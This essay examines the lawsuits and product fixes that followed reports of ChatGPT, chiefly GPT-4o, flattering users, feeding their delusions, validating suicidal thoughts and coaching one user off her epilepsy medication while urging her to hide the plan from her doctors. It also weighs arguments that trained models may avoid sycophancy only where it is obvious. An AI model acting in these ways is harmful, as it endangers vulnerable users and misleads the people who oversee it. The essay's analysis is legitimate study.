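The adults who switched back to GPT-4o did so voluntarily because they preferred it, and many of them probably came to no harm. But the people most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to switch back, and they presumably included many who had come to depend on it. So few people switched back that an average across all ChatGPT conversations would barely change.

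OpenAI loosened its restrictions again in the autumn. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now let ChatGPT behave more like a friend for those who wanted it. Users could choose personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky". GPT-5.1, which followed in November, was warmer by default. These changes don't have to make ChatGPT reinforce delusions again. A chatbot can be friendly and still tell a user that his neighbours are not spying on him, although it is easy to confuse warmth with agreement when training a model.

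In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The model left the consumer app on 13 February, a date that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* also gives. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.1 percent would be 800,000, though the number on any one day would be lower. These users had kept access to GPT-4o for six months after OpenAI first removed it.

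### Safeguards after the Raine suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to their son's misuse of ChatGPT.

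OpenAI published a post on the day of the suit listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This is a serious weakness because the people in the reported cases had often talked to ChatGPT for weeks.

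OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the suit. A parent who links an account with a teenager's can restrict some features, set hours of use, and receive an alert if the teenager appears to be planning self-harm. The controls work only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager accepts the link. A family that doesn't know anything is wrong is unlikely to have set them up.

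In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to better recognise distress and calm such conversations. By November it was also searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, which it had not done in March, and prompting users to take breaks during long sessions. The search gives OpenAI information it lacked during the earlier failure, and the update changes what a distressed person reads.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for the company to alert when a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. It may help people who know they are vulnerable and have someone to name, but a person in the middle of a delusion may see no reason to turn it on.

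OpenAI later offered a separate version for teenagers, ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" in an assessment of 7 October 2026, the same rating it had given Character.AI a year and a half earlier. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon's complaint against OpenAI relies on this assessment, in which the product offered no help in a quarter of the cases that called for a crisis response. Oregon also alleges that until August 2026 anyone over 13 could open an account without OpenAI confirming that a parent had given permission.

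### The lawsuits by date of harm

Families usually sue months after a death, and the model the person used may be gone by then. A lawsuit filed in 2026 can therefore describe the ChatGPT of early 2025. The table lists the main suits over self-harm, delusions and dangerous health advice in order of when the harm happened, as far as the dates are public. In every case the link to ChatGPT is the plaintiffs' allegation.

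| Person | Alleged harm | Date of harm | Suit filed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicide | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17; Joshua Enneking, 26; Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Suicide | April 2025 or later | 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Hannah Madden, 32; Allan Brooks, 48; Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusions | April 2025 or later | 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Accidental overdose | May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | GPT-4o |
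| Alice Carrier | Suicide | July 2025 | 11 June 2026 | Probably GPT-4o, then the default |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicide | July 2025 | 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killing, then suicide | August 2025 | December 2025 (two suits) | GPT-4o |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | Suicide | November 2025 | January 2026 | "ChatGPT 4", probably GPT-4o |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | Death after stopping epilepsy medication | 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | GPT-4o |
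| Mathias Habib, 15 | Suicide | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Not named; GPT-4o had been retired |

Most of the harm in the table falls between April and August 2025. In their petition to have the first eight cases handled together, the plaintiffs' lawyers likewise say that all eight involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the petition and notes that it is partisan. This timing fits the view that the spring updates made ChatGPT more dangerous, but it may also reflect which clients the lawyers accepted, since cases about the same model are easier to argue together.

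CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported in June 2026 that Carrier's mother had sued 11 months after her daughter's death. By then GPT-5 had been the default for ten months and GPT-4o was no longer available. The case adds to the evidence about the summer of 2025 and does not show a new failure in 2026.

Nelson died in May 2025 from a combination of drugs and alcohol. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* reports his parents' allegation that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use and warned him of the risks, but began giving him information about doses and combinations after GPT-4o came out. If they are right, a safeguard that worked in an older model failed in its replacement. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the version he used was no longer available.

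Gordon's case came after both GPT-5 and the October update. His mother alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and turned his favourite childhood book into what her complaint calls a "suicide lullaby". OpenAI called his death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* gives the model as "ChatGPT 4". If this means GPT-4o, as seems likely, he died while using a model that OpenAI had withdrawn in August and then restored. His death would then be evidence mainly about the harm of bringing GPT-4o back, and only slightly about how well GPT-5 was working.

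Wan died the day before GPT-4o left the app. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a schedule, not approved by any doctor, for her to stop taking her epilepsy medication, and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. RadarOnline's tabloid article *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits Over Its Alleged Role* (2026) reports that she sent and received 10,761 messages in September 2025, about 360 a day. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and again said that the model was now discontinued. That answer is weaker here than in Nelson's case, because the company had known for nine months that GPT-4o was too agreeable and was still selling access to it when Wan died. A newer model might also have given her bad advice.

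Habib's death is the only one in the table that came after GPT-4o's retirement. He was a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had used ChatGPT for about three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account. In January 2026 he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid getting into something harmful. His parents allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it had information about his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and nobody had alerted his parents.

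LBCI's article includes no reply from OpenAI, and the allegations are untested. But if the conversations went as the family describes, they are the strongest evidence in these suits that the fixes did not correct a serious fault. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5, the October update and parental alerts, though the alerts could reach his parents only if they had linked their account to his. One death is not enough evidence to estimate how often newer models fail in this way.

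Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, filed two more suits the same week for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. They allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which both are recovering. A Californian with bipolar disorder had made a similar claim in July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI usually answers such suits by saying that it works with clinicians to keep strengthening ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

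The small number of 2026 deaths also does not prove that the product got safer. The suits in the table came about two to twelve months after the harm, and California generally gives families two years to sue over a death, so the list of suits over 2026 deaths will not be complete until the end of 2028.

### The state of the cases in court

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together 12 California cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. They include Raine's, Shamblin's, Gordon's and the suit over Adams's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. It probably also counted a case on the plaintiffs' list that the judge declined to include because he had no proof of proper notice.

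The number has since grown. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report of 1 December, puts it at 33. That figure is plausible because the lawyers have filed many new suits and expect them to join, but the court's own order confirms only the original 12.

Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and motions for all the cases, which should eventually save time, but it delayed them at first. The order put every case on hold until a trial judge was assigned and barred new motions over the disclosure of evidence in the meantime. OpenAI supported coordination, while the plaintiffs in two of the most prominent suits, the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate, opposed it.

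No trial date for the coordinated cases had become public by early December 2026, and no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. One basic legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the strictest liability rules apply only to products. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but the California court does not have to follow that ruling.

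The one notable ruling so far is procedural. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks after the estate of his mother, Adams, sued in state court, and OpenAI argued that the second suit should not go ahead alongside the first. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide are partly different questions, but he did not decide either one.

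OpenAI also faces suits over violence against other people. On 2 September 2026, people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 separate complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. They claim that executives put the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). These complaints are separate from the 33 coordinated state cases and mostly raise a different question: what a company should do when a user seems dangerous to others.

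State governments later sued OpenAI as well. Florida filed in June 2026, eight more states on 14 October and Oregon on 17 November. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI promised parents a safe product while it knew of the dangers, and that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged. Oregon seeks at least $2.035 billion, a sum based on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it.

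Some plaintiffs want changes to the product. Nelson's parents asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives personal advice based on medical records. Habib's parents want limits on children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe for them. By early December, no court had ordered either kind of change. Every correction OpenAI made in this period was its own decision, though it made several under the threat of litigation.

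### How long each change took, and how far it went

OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 is a reasonable starting point for delusions and emotional dependence, because press reports of delusions began within days. For suicide, the clearest starting point is the Raine suit. The table counts calendar months and ignores the day of the month.

| Change | What it altered | From the post of May 2025 | From the Raine suit of August 2025 |
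|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of HH, April 2025 | Model, back to the March version | Earlier | Earlier |
| GPT-5 as default, August 2025 | Model, for most users | 3 | Earlier |
| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | Access, loosened for paying users | 3 | Earlier |
| Parental controls, September 2025 | Settings and alerts, for linked teenagers | 4 | 1 |
| Update to GPT-5, October 2025 | Model | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Access, for all users of the app | 9 | 6 |
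| Trusted Contact, May 2026 | Alerts, for adults who choose it | 12 | 9 |

The April rollback was a very fast but partial correction. It dealt with the flattery that ordinary users found ridiculous, but left in place the version that was already worrying some people around heavier users.

The record from May to early August is consistent with the failure going uncorrected. OpenAI was preparing changes, but no fix it released in those months is known to have made the default model reinforce delusions less. At least two of the deaths in the lawsuits, Carrier's and Shamblin's, occurred in July.

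GPT-5 was a late correction for people who stayed with the default model. It took three months, whereas Character.AI took 13 months from its first lawsuit to a change that clearly reduced exposure. This comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI could have learned from Garcia's suit against Character.AI in October 2024, ten months before GPT-5. OpenAI also had its own experience, because Replika once ran on its models. In 2020 an OpenAI policy researcher, Gretchen Krueger, tested how the models handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that they sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance.

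For subscribers who went back to GPT-4o, the problem was corrected and then recurred. The recurrence lasted six months and affected a small share of users. Wan's death fell within those six months, and Gordon's probably did too. OpenAI could have ended the recurrence at any time, since it had already shown that it could withdraw the model in a day.

ChatGPT's failures seem to have been partly corrected since February 2026. The default model is better than GPT-4o was, but Common Sense Media found frequent failures in the version for teenagers, and the Habib complaint describes a failure over several months.

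## The case that correction cannot be relied on

The slow and partial fixes at Character.AI and OpenAI have persuaded some people that nobody should count on companies to correct AI failures in time. They make two arguments, which are often mixed together. The inability argument is that developers tried to stop the behaviour and couldn't. The unwillingness argument is that companies could have stopped it sooner and chose not to. The difference matters because a new law or a large damages award can make a company more willing to fix a failure, but it can't supply a technique that nobody has.

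### The inability argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written that August for the book's online supplement, uses the chatbot cases as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that chatbots also do a lot of good. The harm itself concerns them less than the fact that the chatbots fed delusions while seeming to know better, and kept doing so while their developers tried to stop it.

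ChatGPT and Claude will agree that they should not encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and can describe how to avoid it. The supplement gives the example of Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI. He escaped his delusion partly by asking a different chatbot about his ideas in a new conversation, where it quickly called them groundless. New York Times journalists then tested this second chatbot and found that it could also slip into feeding a delusion.

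Yudkowsky and Soares expect the objection that many of these people would have become ill anyway. ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users by their figures, and about 3 percent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. They answer by imagining a man called John, who agrees that flattery makes psychosis worse but often tells friends on the edge of psychosis that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if every one of those friends would have broken down without him. This answers the objection well, because the argument then depends on what the chatbot wrote and not on whether it made anyone ill. But it also depends heavily on how often the chatbot wrote such things, since people would judge John less harshly if he did this once in ten thousand conversations.

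Yudkowsky and Soares first cite changes to ChatGPT's system prompt as evidence that developers tried to fix the problem. On 25 April 2025 the prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe". By 28 April it told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI then said it was refining its training and adding guardrails. In August it released GPT-5, which by its own figures cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. Yet a July essay showed that chatbots still easily started feeding delusions, and ChatGPT was still flattering users on 19 August.

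The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots can describe how to avoid feeding a delusion, and feed it anyway, so they do not simply lack the knowledge.
2. Developers did not intend this behaviour, and it embarrassed them in public, so they had good reason to stop it.
3. They made sustained efforts for months, and the behaviour continued.
4. The best explanation is that training gives models drives that only roughly match what developers were aiming for. In the supplement's words, "you don't get what you train for".
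5. Later patches will suppress the visible symptoms and leave those drives in place.

Therefore, people cannot rely on developers to correct such faults in much more capable systems, where a hidden drive could do far more damage.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a version of premise 5 during the week of the April rollback. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports his warning that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". This warning is useful because it can be tested. If he is right, flattery should become less common in developers' tests but persist where it is harder to spot, such as late in a long conversation about a user's private theory of physics.

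### Whether four months was long enough

The most obvious reply is that August 2025 was too early to judge. Less than four months had passed since the April update, and on 19 August GPT-5 had been out for only 12 days. By then subscribers could switch back to GPT-4o, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify which model was still flattering people.

Premise 3 also overstates how focused the efforts were. For most of those months, the default model was still the March version that OpenAI had restored. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the companies had announced little about psychosis specifically, so they use the response to flattery as a stand-in. But a few weeks of failed work on flattery is weak evidence about what a serious attempt to stop chatbots from reinforcing delusions would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that four months is a long time if AI capabilities are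 rising quickly. That would support the claim that correction is slow, but premise 4 requires a stronger claim.

### Whether the cause is deep

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. In a companion page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider that a model might temporarily lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation. That would be a fairly ordinary defect, and it fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. They think a peculiar mix of drives from training is more likely, but concede that "we can only speculate".

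A simpler explanation is the one OpenAI gave for the April update, that its training put too much weight on what users liked. If that is right, the model behaved more or less as OpenAI had trained it to, and the mistake was in what OpenAI chose to train for.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives much the same explanation when defending the book against a critical review. He attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy directly to training on human approval. He still thinks the problem is deep, because a good adviser must sometimes tell people what they do not want to hear, and training on approval penalises that. He argues that a model trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

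This is a limit on human feedback, but developers can partly avoid it by changing what they reward. Harms himself observes that Anthropic has trained Claude less on human ratings and more on written principles that an AI applies. He calls Claude probably the most visibly well-behaved model, though he does not think it is aligned either. The chatbot record is good evidence that a company can train a model toward the wrong goal for months, but much weaker evidence that models acquire unintended drives even when the goal is right. The book's larger thesis depends mainly on the second claim.

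A related reply is that if retraining reduces a tendency, nobody has shown that the tendency has a deep cause. GPT-5 was a newly trained model, so the improvement did not come only from a filter in front of GPT-4o. But training can teach a model to avoid only the examples its developers thought of, as Adler feared, and a lower rate on OpenAI's own test could result from either that or a real fix.

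### What would count against it

Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to reduce the problem, given time, because it was visible and hurt the companies' reputations. In two footnotes to the page on psychosis, they say there is a decent chance that companies will get it under control, and that they would not be surprised to see it "mostly solved eventually". They think such a solution would hide this particular weirdness without fixing its source.

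So anyone who cites GPT-5's improvement as a refutation has misread them. But if failures that persist support their theory and failures that disappear are compatible with it, it is fair to ask what would count against it.

A fix should still count a little against the theory that the cause is deep. As an illustration with invented numbers, someone might think a deep cause and a shallow cause are equally likely, and that companies have a 60 percent chance of mostly suppressing the behaviour within two years if the cause is deep and a 90 percent chance if it is shallow. If the companies succeed, the probability of a deep cause falls from 50 to 40 percent. If they fail, it rises to 80 percent. On these numbers, a persistent failure is much stronger evidence for the theory than a fix is against it. That difference is reasonable as long as the theory's supporters become slightly less confident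 when a fix comes.

Some results would count for more:

- The fix spreads to cases that nobody trained for. A model that learned not to encourage messianic beliefs would also stop urging people off their medication, for instance, and would do so in other languages.
- The behaviour stays away when the developer removes the system prompt and filters, or when the conversation goes on for days.
- No comparable failure takes its place.

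The last of these tests a prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares do make. They expect that when companies suppress one bad behaviour, another will appear. The prediction is vague, because chatbots do odd things all the time and almost any of them could count as the new bad behaviour. It would be more informative if its supporters named in advance which new failures would share a cause with the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares also exempt AI systems clever enough to fake good behaviour, so the prediction may become untestable when it matters most.

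Harms goes further and says that even if tests for scheming and misbehaviour all looked fine, he would not believe that language models are aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. This may be a sensible attitude for someone deciding whether to trust a superhuman system, but it means that good behaviour in today's chatbots could hardly change his mind. Their bad behaviour should therefore do little to persuade others.

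### A direct reply from an AI company

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied to the supplement in detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that the supplement's six examples of "alien drives", which include ChatGPT's sycophancy and the psychosis cases, are all recognisably human and rare.

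They have a point that flattery is a very human vice, but this does little to rebut the inability argument. A very human fault can be just as hard for developers to train out as a strange one.

They also dispute the claim that you don't get what you train for. They say someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will predictably come to see it as immoral. This example doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree that chatbots have learned to call the behaviour wrong but object that the chatbots do it anyway, just as many people have lent at interest while believing it was a sin.

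Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about how models get corrected. They argue that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them over successive versions, even though it never found a complete solution to alignment. GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4o fits that pattern, but in the spring of 2025 two updates in a row made a widely used model worse in an important respect. Repeated correction can improve models over the long run and still leave users with a worse one for six months.

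They also compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people know much more about what colleagues are usually like than about what produces a chatbot's behaviour.

### The unwillingness argument

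In 2020, the OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger tested the company's models, which the Replika app used at the time. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Krueger was alarmed that people were trusting a model that nobody had trained to give therapy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the debate that followed inside OpenAI, in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. In 2025, Krueger said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had been risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only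 foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Her statement is credible because she did the tests and took part in the debate at the time. It shows that people inside OpenAI understood the general danger of vulnerable people relying on a chatbot, but not that anyone foresaw ChatGPT persuading an accountant that he lived in a simulation. OpenAI did respond in 2021, though its new rule dealt more with sexual content than with dependence. By late 2025 the company was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would undo that rule.

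According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o with features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", including human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability and a memory that stores intimate details. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Jacob Irwin, alleges that ChatGPT changed without warning in 2025 and endlessly affirmed that he had discovered a theory that would let people travel faster than light. Irwin, who works in cybersecurity, had used it effectively for two years before then. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. The complaint calls this a foreseeable consequence of OpenAI's choices and "neither an accident nor a coincidence". Fortune (2025) quotes the same phrase from the suit over Amaurie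 Lacey's death, which blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". OpenAI has responded to such suits by pointing to its work with clinicians.

The repeated wording suggests a shared legal strategy, so the two complaints should not count as independent evidence of intent. Lawyers also have good reason to allege that a company made a choice, because it is easier to hold the company liable for a danger it could have avoided. Cutting safety tests short is mostly a failure of prevention. It affects correction only indirectly, because a company that does not test for a fault will be slower to notice it.

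Critics of engagement-driven design blame the business model. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology built to capture attention, describes a pattern of ordinary chatbot use growing into dependence or delusion. It attributes this to design that maximises engagement through artificial intimacy and constant validation. Carlton (2025), who works there, blames a reckless race for market share and gives the example of Raine, who began with homework questions in September 2024 and was spending four hours a day with ChatGPT by March 2025. OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people returning to ChatGPT is a sign that they find it useful.

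### Why the two arguments conflict

People who make one of these arguments often make the other too. The Center for Humane Technology blames "underlying architecture" as well as design choices, which sounds more like the argument from inability. In June 2025, two months before the supplement described how hard the companies were trying, Yudkowsky told The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" (reprinted in Longreads, 2025). Harms also thinks that many leaders of AI companies care more about engagement and profit than about careful training.

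The argument that companies choose not to fix problems is compatible with the argument that they can't. A company might ignore a problem while it is profitable, start trying to fix it once the press notices, and then find that it can't. But the same months of failure cannot fully support both arguments. If OpenAI was hardly trying, its failure is weak evidence of what real effort could achieve. If it was trying as hard as it could, the charge that it chose not to act is much weaker, although it could still have withdrawn GPT-4o altogether.

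The arguments also predict different things:

| Situation | If developers could not fix it | If companies chose not to |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes a serious effort | The behaviour continues, or moves to places that tests miss | The behaviour falls quickly |
| Lawsuits or laws make the harm expensive | More announcements, with little change in behaviour | A sharp fall soon afterwards |
| The pressure eases | No particular change | The behaviour returns as the company loosens its rules |
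| Companies have different business models | Similar failures everywhere | Worse failures where revenue depends on time spent chatting |

The record up to the end of 2026 suggests that companies' decisions about access to their chatbots reflected unwillingness to correct harms more than inability. No technical obstacle forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, and Character.AI could have ended open-ended chat for minors long before it did. The record is less clear on how the models behave. GPT-5 was a substantial improvement within months, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument that companies are unable to correct their models, but serious failures remained in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers after more than a year of lawsuits.

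Some of the difficulty involves both inability and unwillingness. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that is as warm as GPT-4o and never reinforces delusions, and companies are unwilling to sell a colder one in the meantime. If a company accepted a clear loss of users to stop the behaviour and its chatbot still reinforced people's delusions, inability would be the better explanation.

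## The case that correction works, but slowly

A more hopeful view is that the companies were slow but the delay was normal. A new product reaches millions of people and harms some of them in ways its makers had not tested for. Reporters find the victims, families sue, legislatures write rules, and engineers change the product, partly in anticipation of such pressure. On this view, the process takes one to three years, about as long as people should expect a consumer safety problem to take to fix.

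People who hold this view can accept most of the unwillingness argument, and don't have to think the companies behaved well, because they rely on outsiders to make delay expensive. But their view holds only if that outside pressure changes the products, and a law or lawsuit can exist for years without doing so.

### Learning from release

OpenAI has long given roughly this reason for releasing its models in stages. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it argued that research and testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, so learning from real use was critical to making it safer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes a similar promise from April 2025, to "share our learnings so that society can make well-informed choices".

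Some chatbot failures will appear only after release, however careful the developer is. A tester who spends an hour with a model cannot reproduce what happens to a lonely person who uses it for three months, and no company could ethically recruit people at risk of psychosis to find out how it affects them.

OpenAI could have learned what was wrong with its flattering April 2025 update from its own testers, before the public pointed it out. Expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had also already written rules telling its models not to be sycophantic.

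After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised better tests, more user trials before release and more openness. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Releasing a product to learn from it works much better if outsiders can check what the company has learned, because otherwise families and reporters have to discover the next failure too.

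### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for the hopeful view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to describe even important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They therefore prefer policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, to drastic attempts to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

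This argument is compatible with regulating chatbots. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against some AI policies does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes. Their approach arguably depends on such laws, because a society that never responds to failures is not resilient.

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to their "AI as Normal Technology" thesis in their newsletter of the same name. They suggested that readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. Similarly, GPT-5's better handling of delusions does not by itself show that institutions can correct AI failures.

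Their argument also fits companion chatbots less well than most uses of AI. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to satisfy regulators, train staff and think about liability, which slows adoption and gives people time to find faults. A 14-year-old needs only a phone to start using a companion chatbot. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human. Attachment to a simulated friend is arguably a change of that kind, and it spread to millions of people without any institution having to approve it.

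### What failures cost the company

Carlsmith is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he agrees with one of the hopeful view's main premises, that safety failures are expensive for the companies responsible. He cites Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also notes that drug companies compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard.

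The Boeing case depended on regulators' power to ground planes, and nobody in the United States has a similar power over chatbots. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in March 2019, less than five months after the first. American regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020, and much of Boeing's loss came from the grounding. A chatbot company can keep selling its product while lawsuits proceed. Its customers may also stay, since most users of a flattering chatbot come to no harm and many like it.

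Legal costs probably helped push Character.AI into bankruptcy, so failures can ruin a small company. A larger company can pay more and wait longer before fixing the problem.

### The outside pressure so far

Governments began to act within a year of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI in October 2024. The table counts calendar months from that lawsuit and dates laws by when they took effect.

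| Measure | Months | What it demands | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 44 attorneys general, August 2025 | 10 | Protection of children from sexualised chats | Unclear; Meta changed its rules that month, after a Reuters report |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | 11 | Information from seven companies | None shown |
| New York's companion law, November 2025 | 13 | A protocol for suicidal users, and reminders that the chatbot is not human | Duty only |
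| Letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | 14 | Testing and safeguards, including against delusional outputs | None shown |
| California's SB 243, January 2026 | 15 | Notices, a suicide protocol, protections for known minors, later reports | Duty only |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, June 2026 | 20 | Damages and an end to the alleged practices | None ordered |
| China's rules on human-like services, July 2026 | 21 | Safeguards for chatbots that imitate people | Two companies reportedly planned to disable some features |
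| Suits by eight more states, October 2026 | 24 | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages | None ordered |

All of this happened within two years, which fits the hopeful view fairly well. The last column is much weaker evidence for it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition depends on what a product can do, whatever the company calls it, so it may well cover ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The operator has to:

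- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

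Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen notes that these damages could add up over repeated conversations.

Much of this only requires what some companies were already doing. Character.AI had introduced similar notices a year before the governor signed the bill, with a reminder after one hour. The law requires a reminder only at least every three hours, which would miss most teenagers on ChatGPT, who OpenAI says spend under 15 minutes a day there on average.

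The suicide protocol could do more, because it concerns what the chatbot writes and protects adults too. The law bars an operator without one from letting its chatbot talk to users, but sets no standard for how often the protocol must succeed.

ZwillGen also points to the word "knows". The extra duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows a user is under 18, and the law does not define what counts as knowing. A company that makes little effort to check ages could argue that it did not know.

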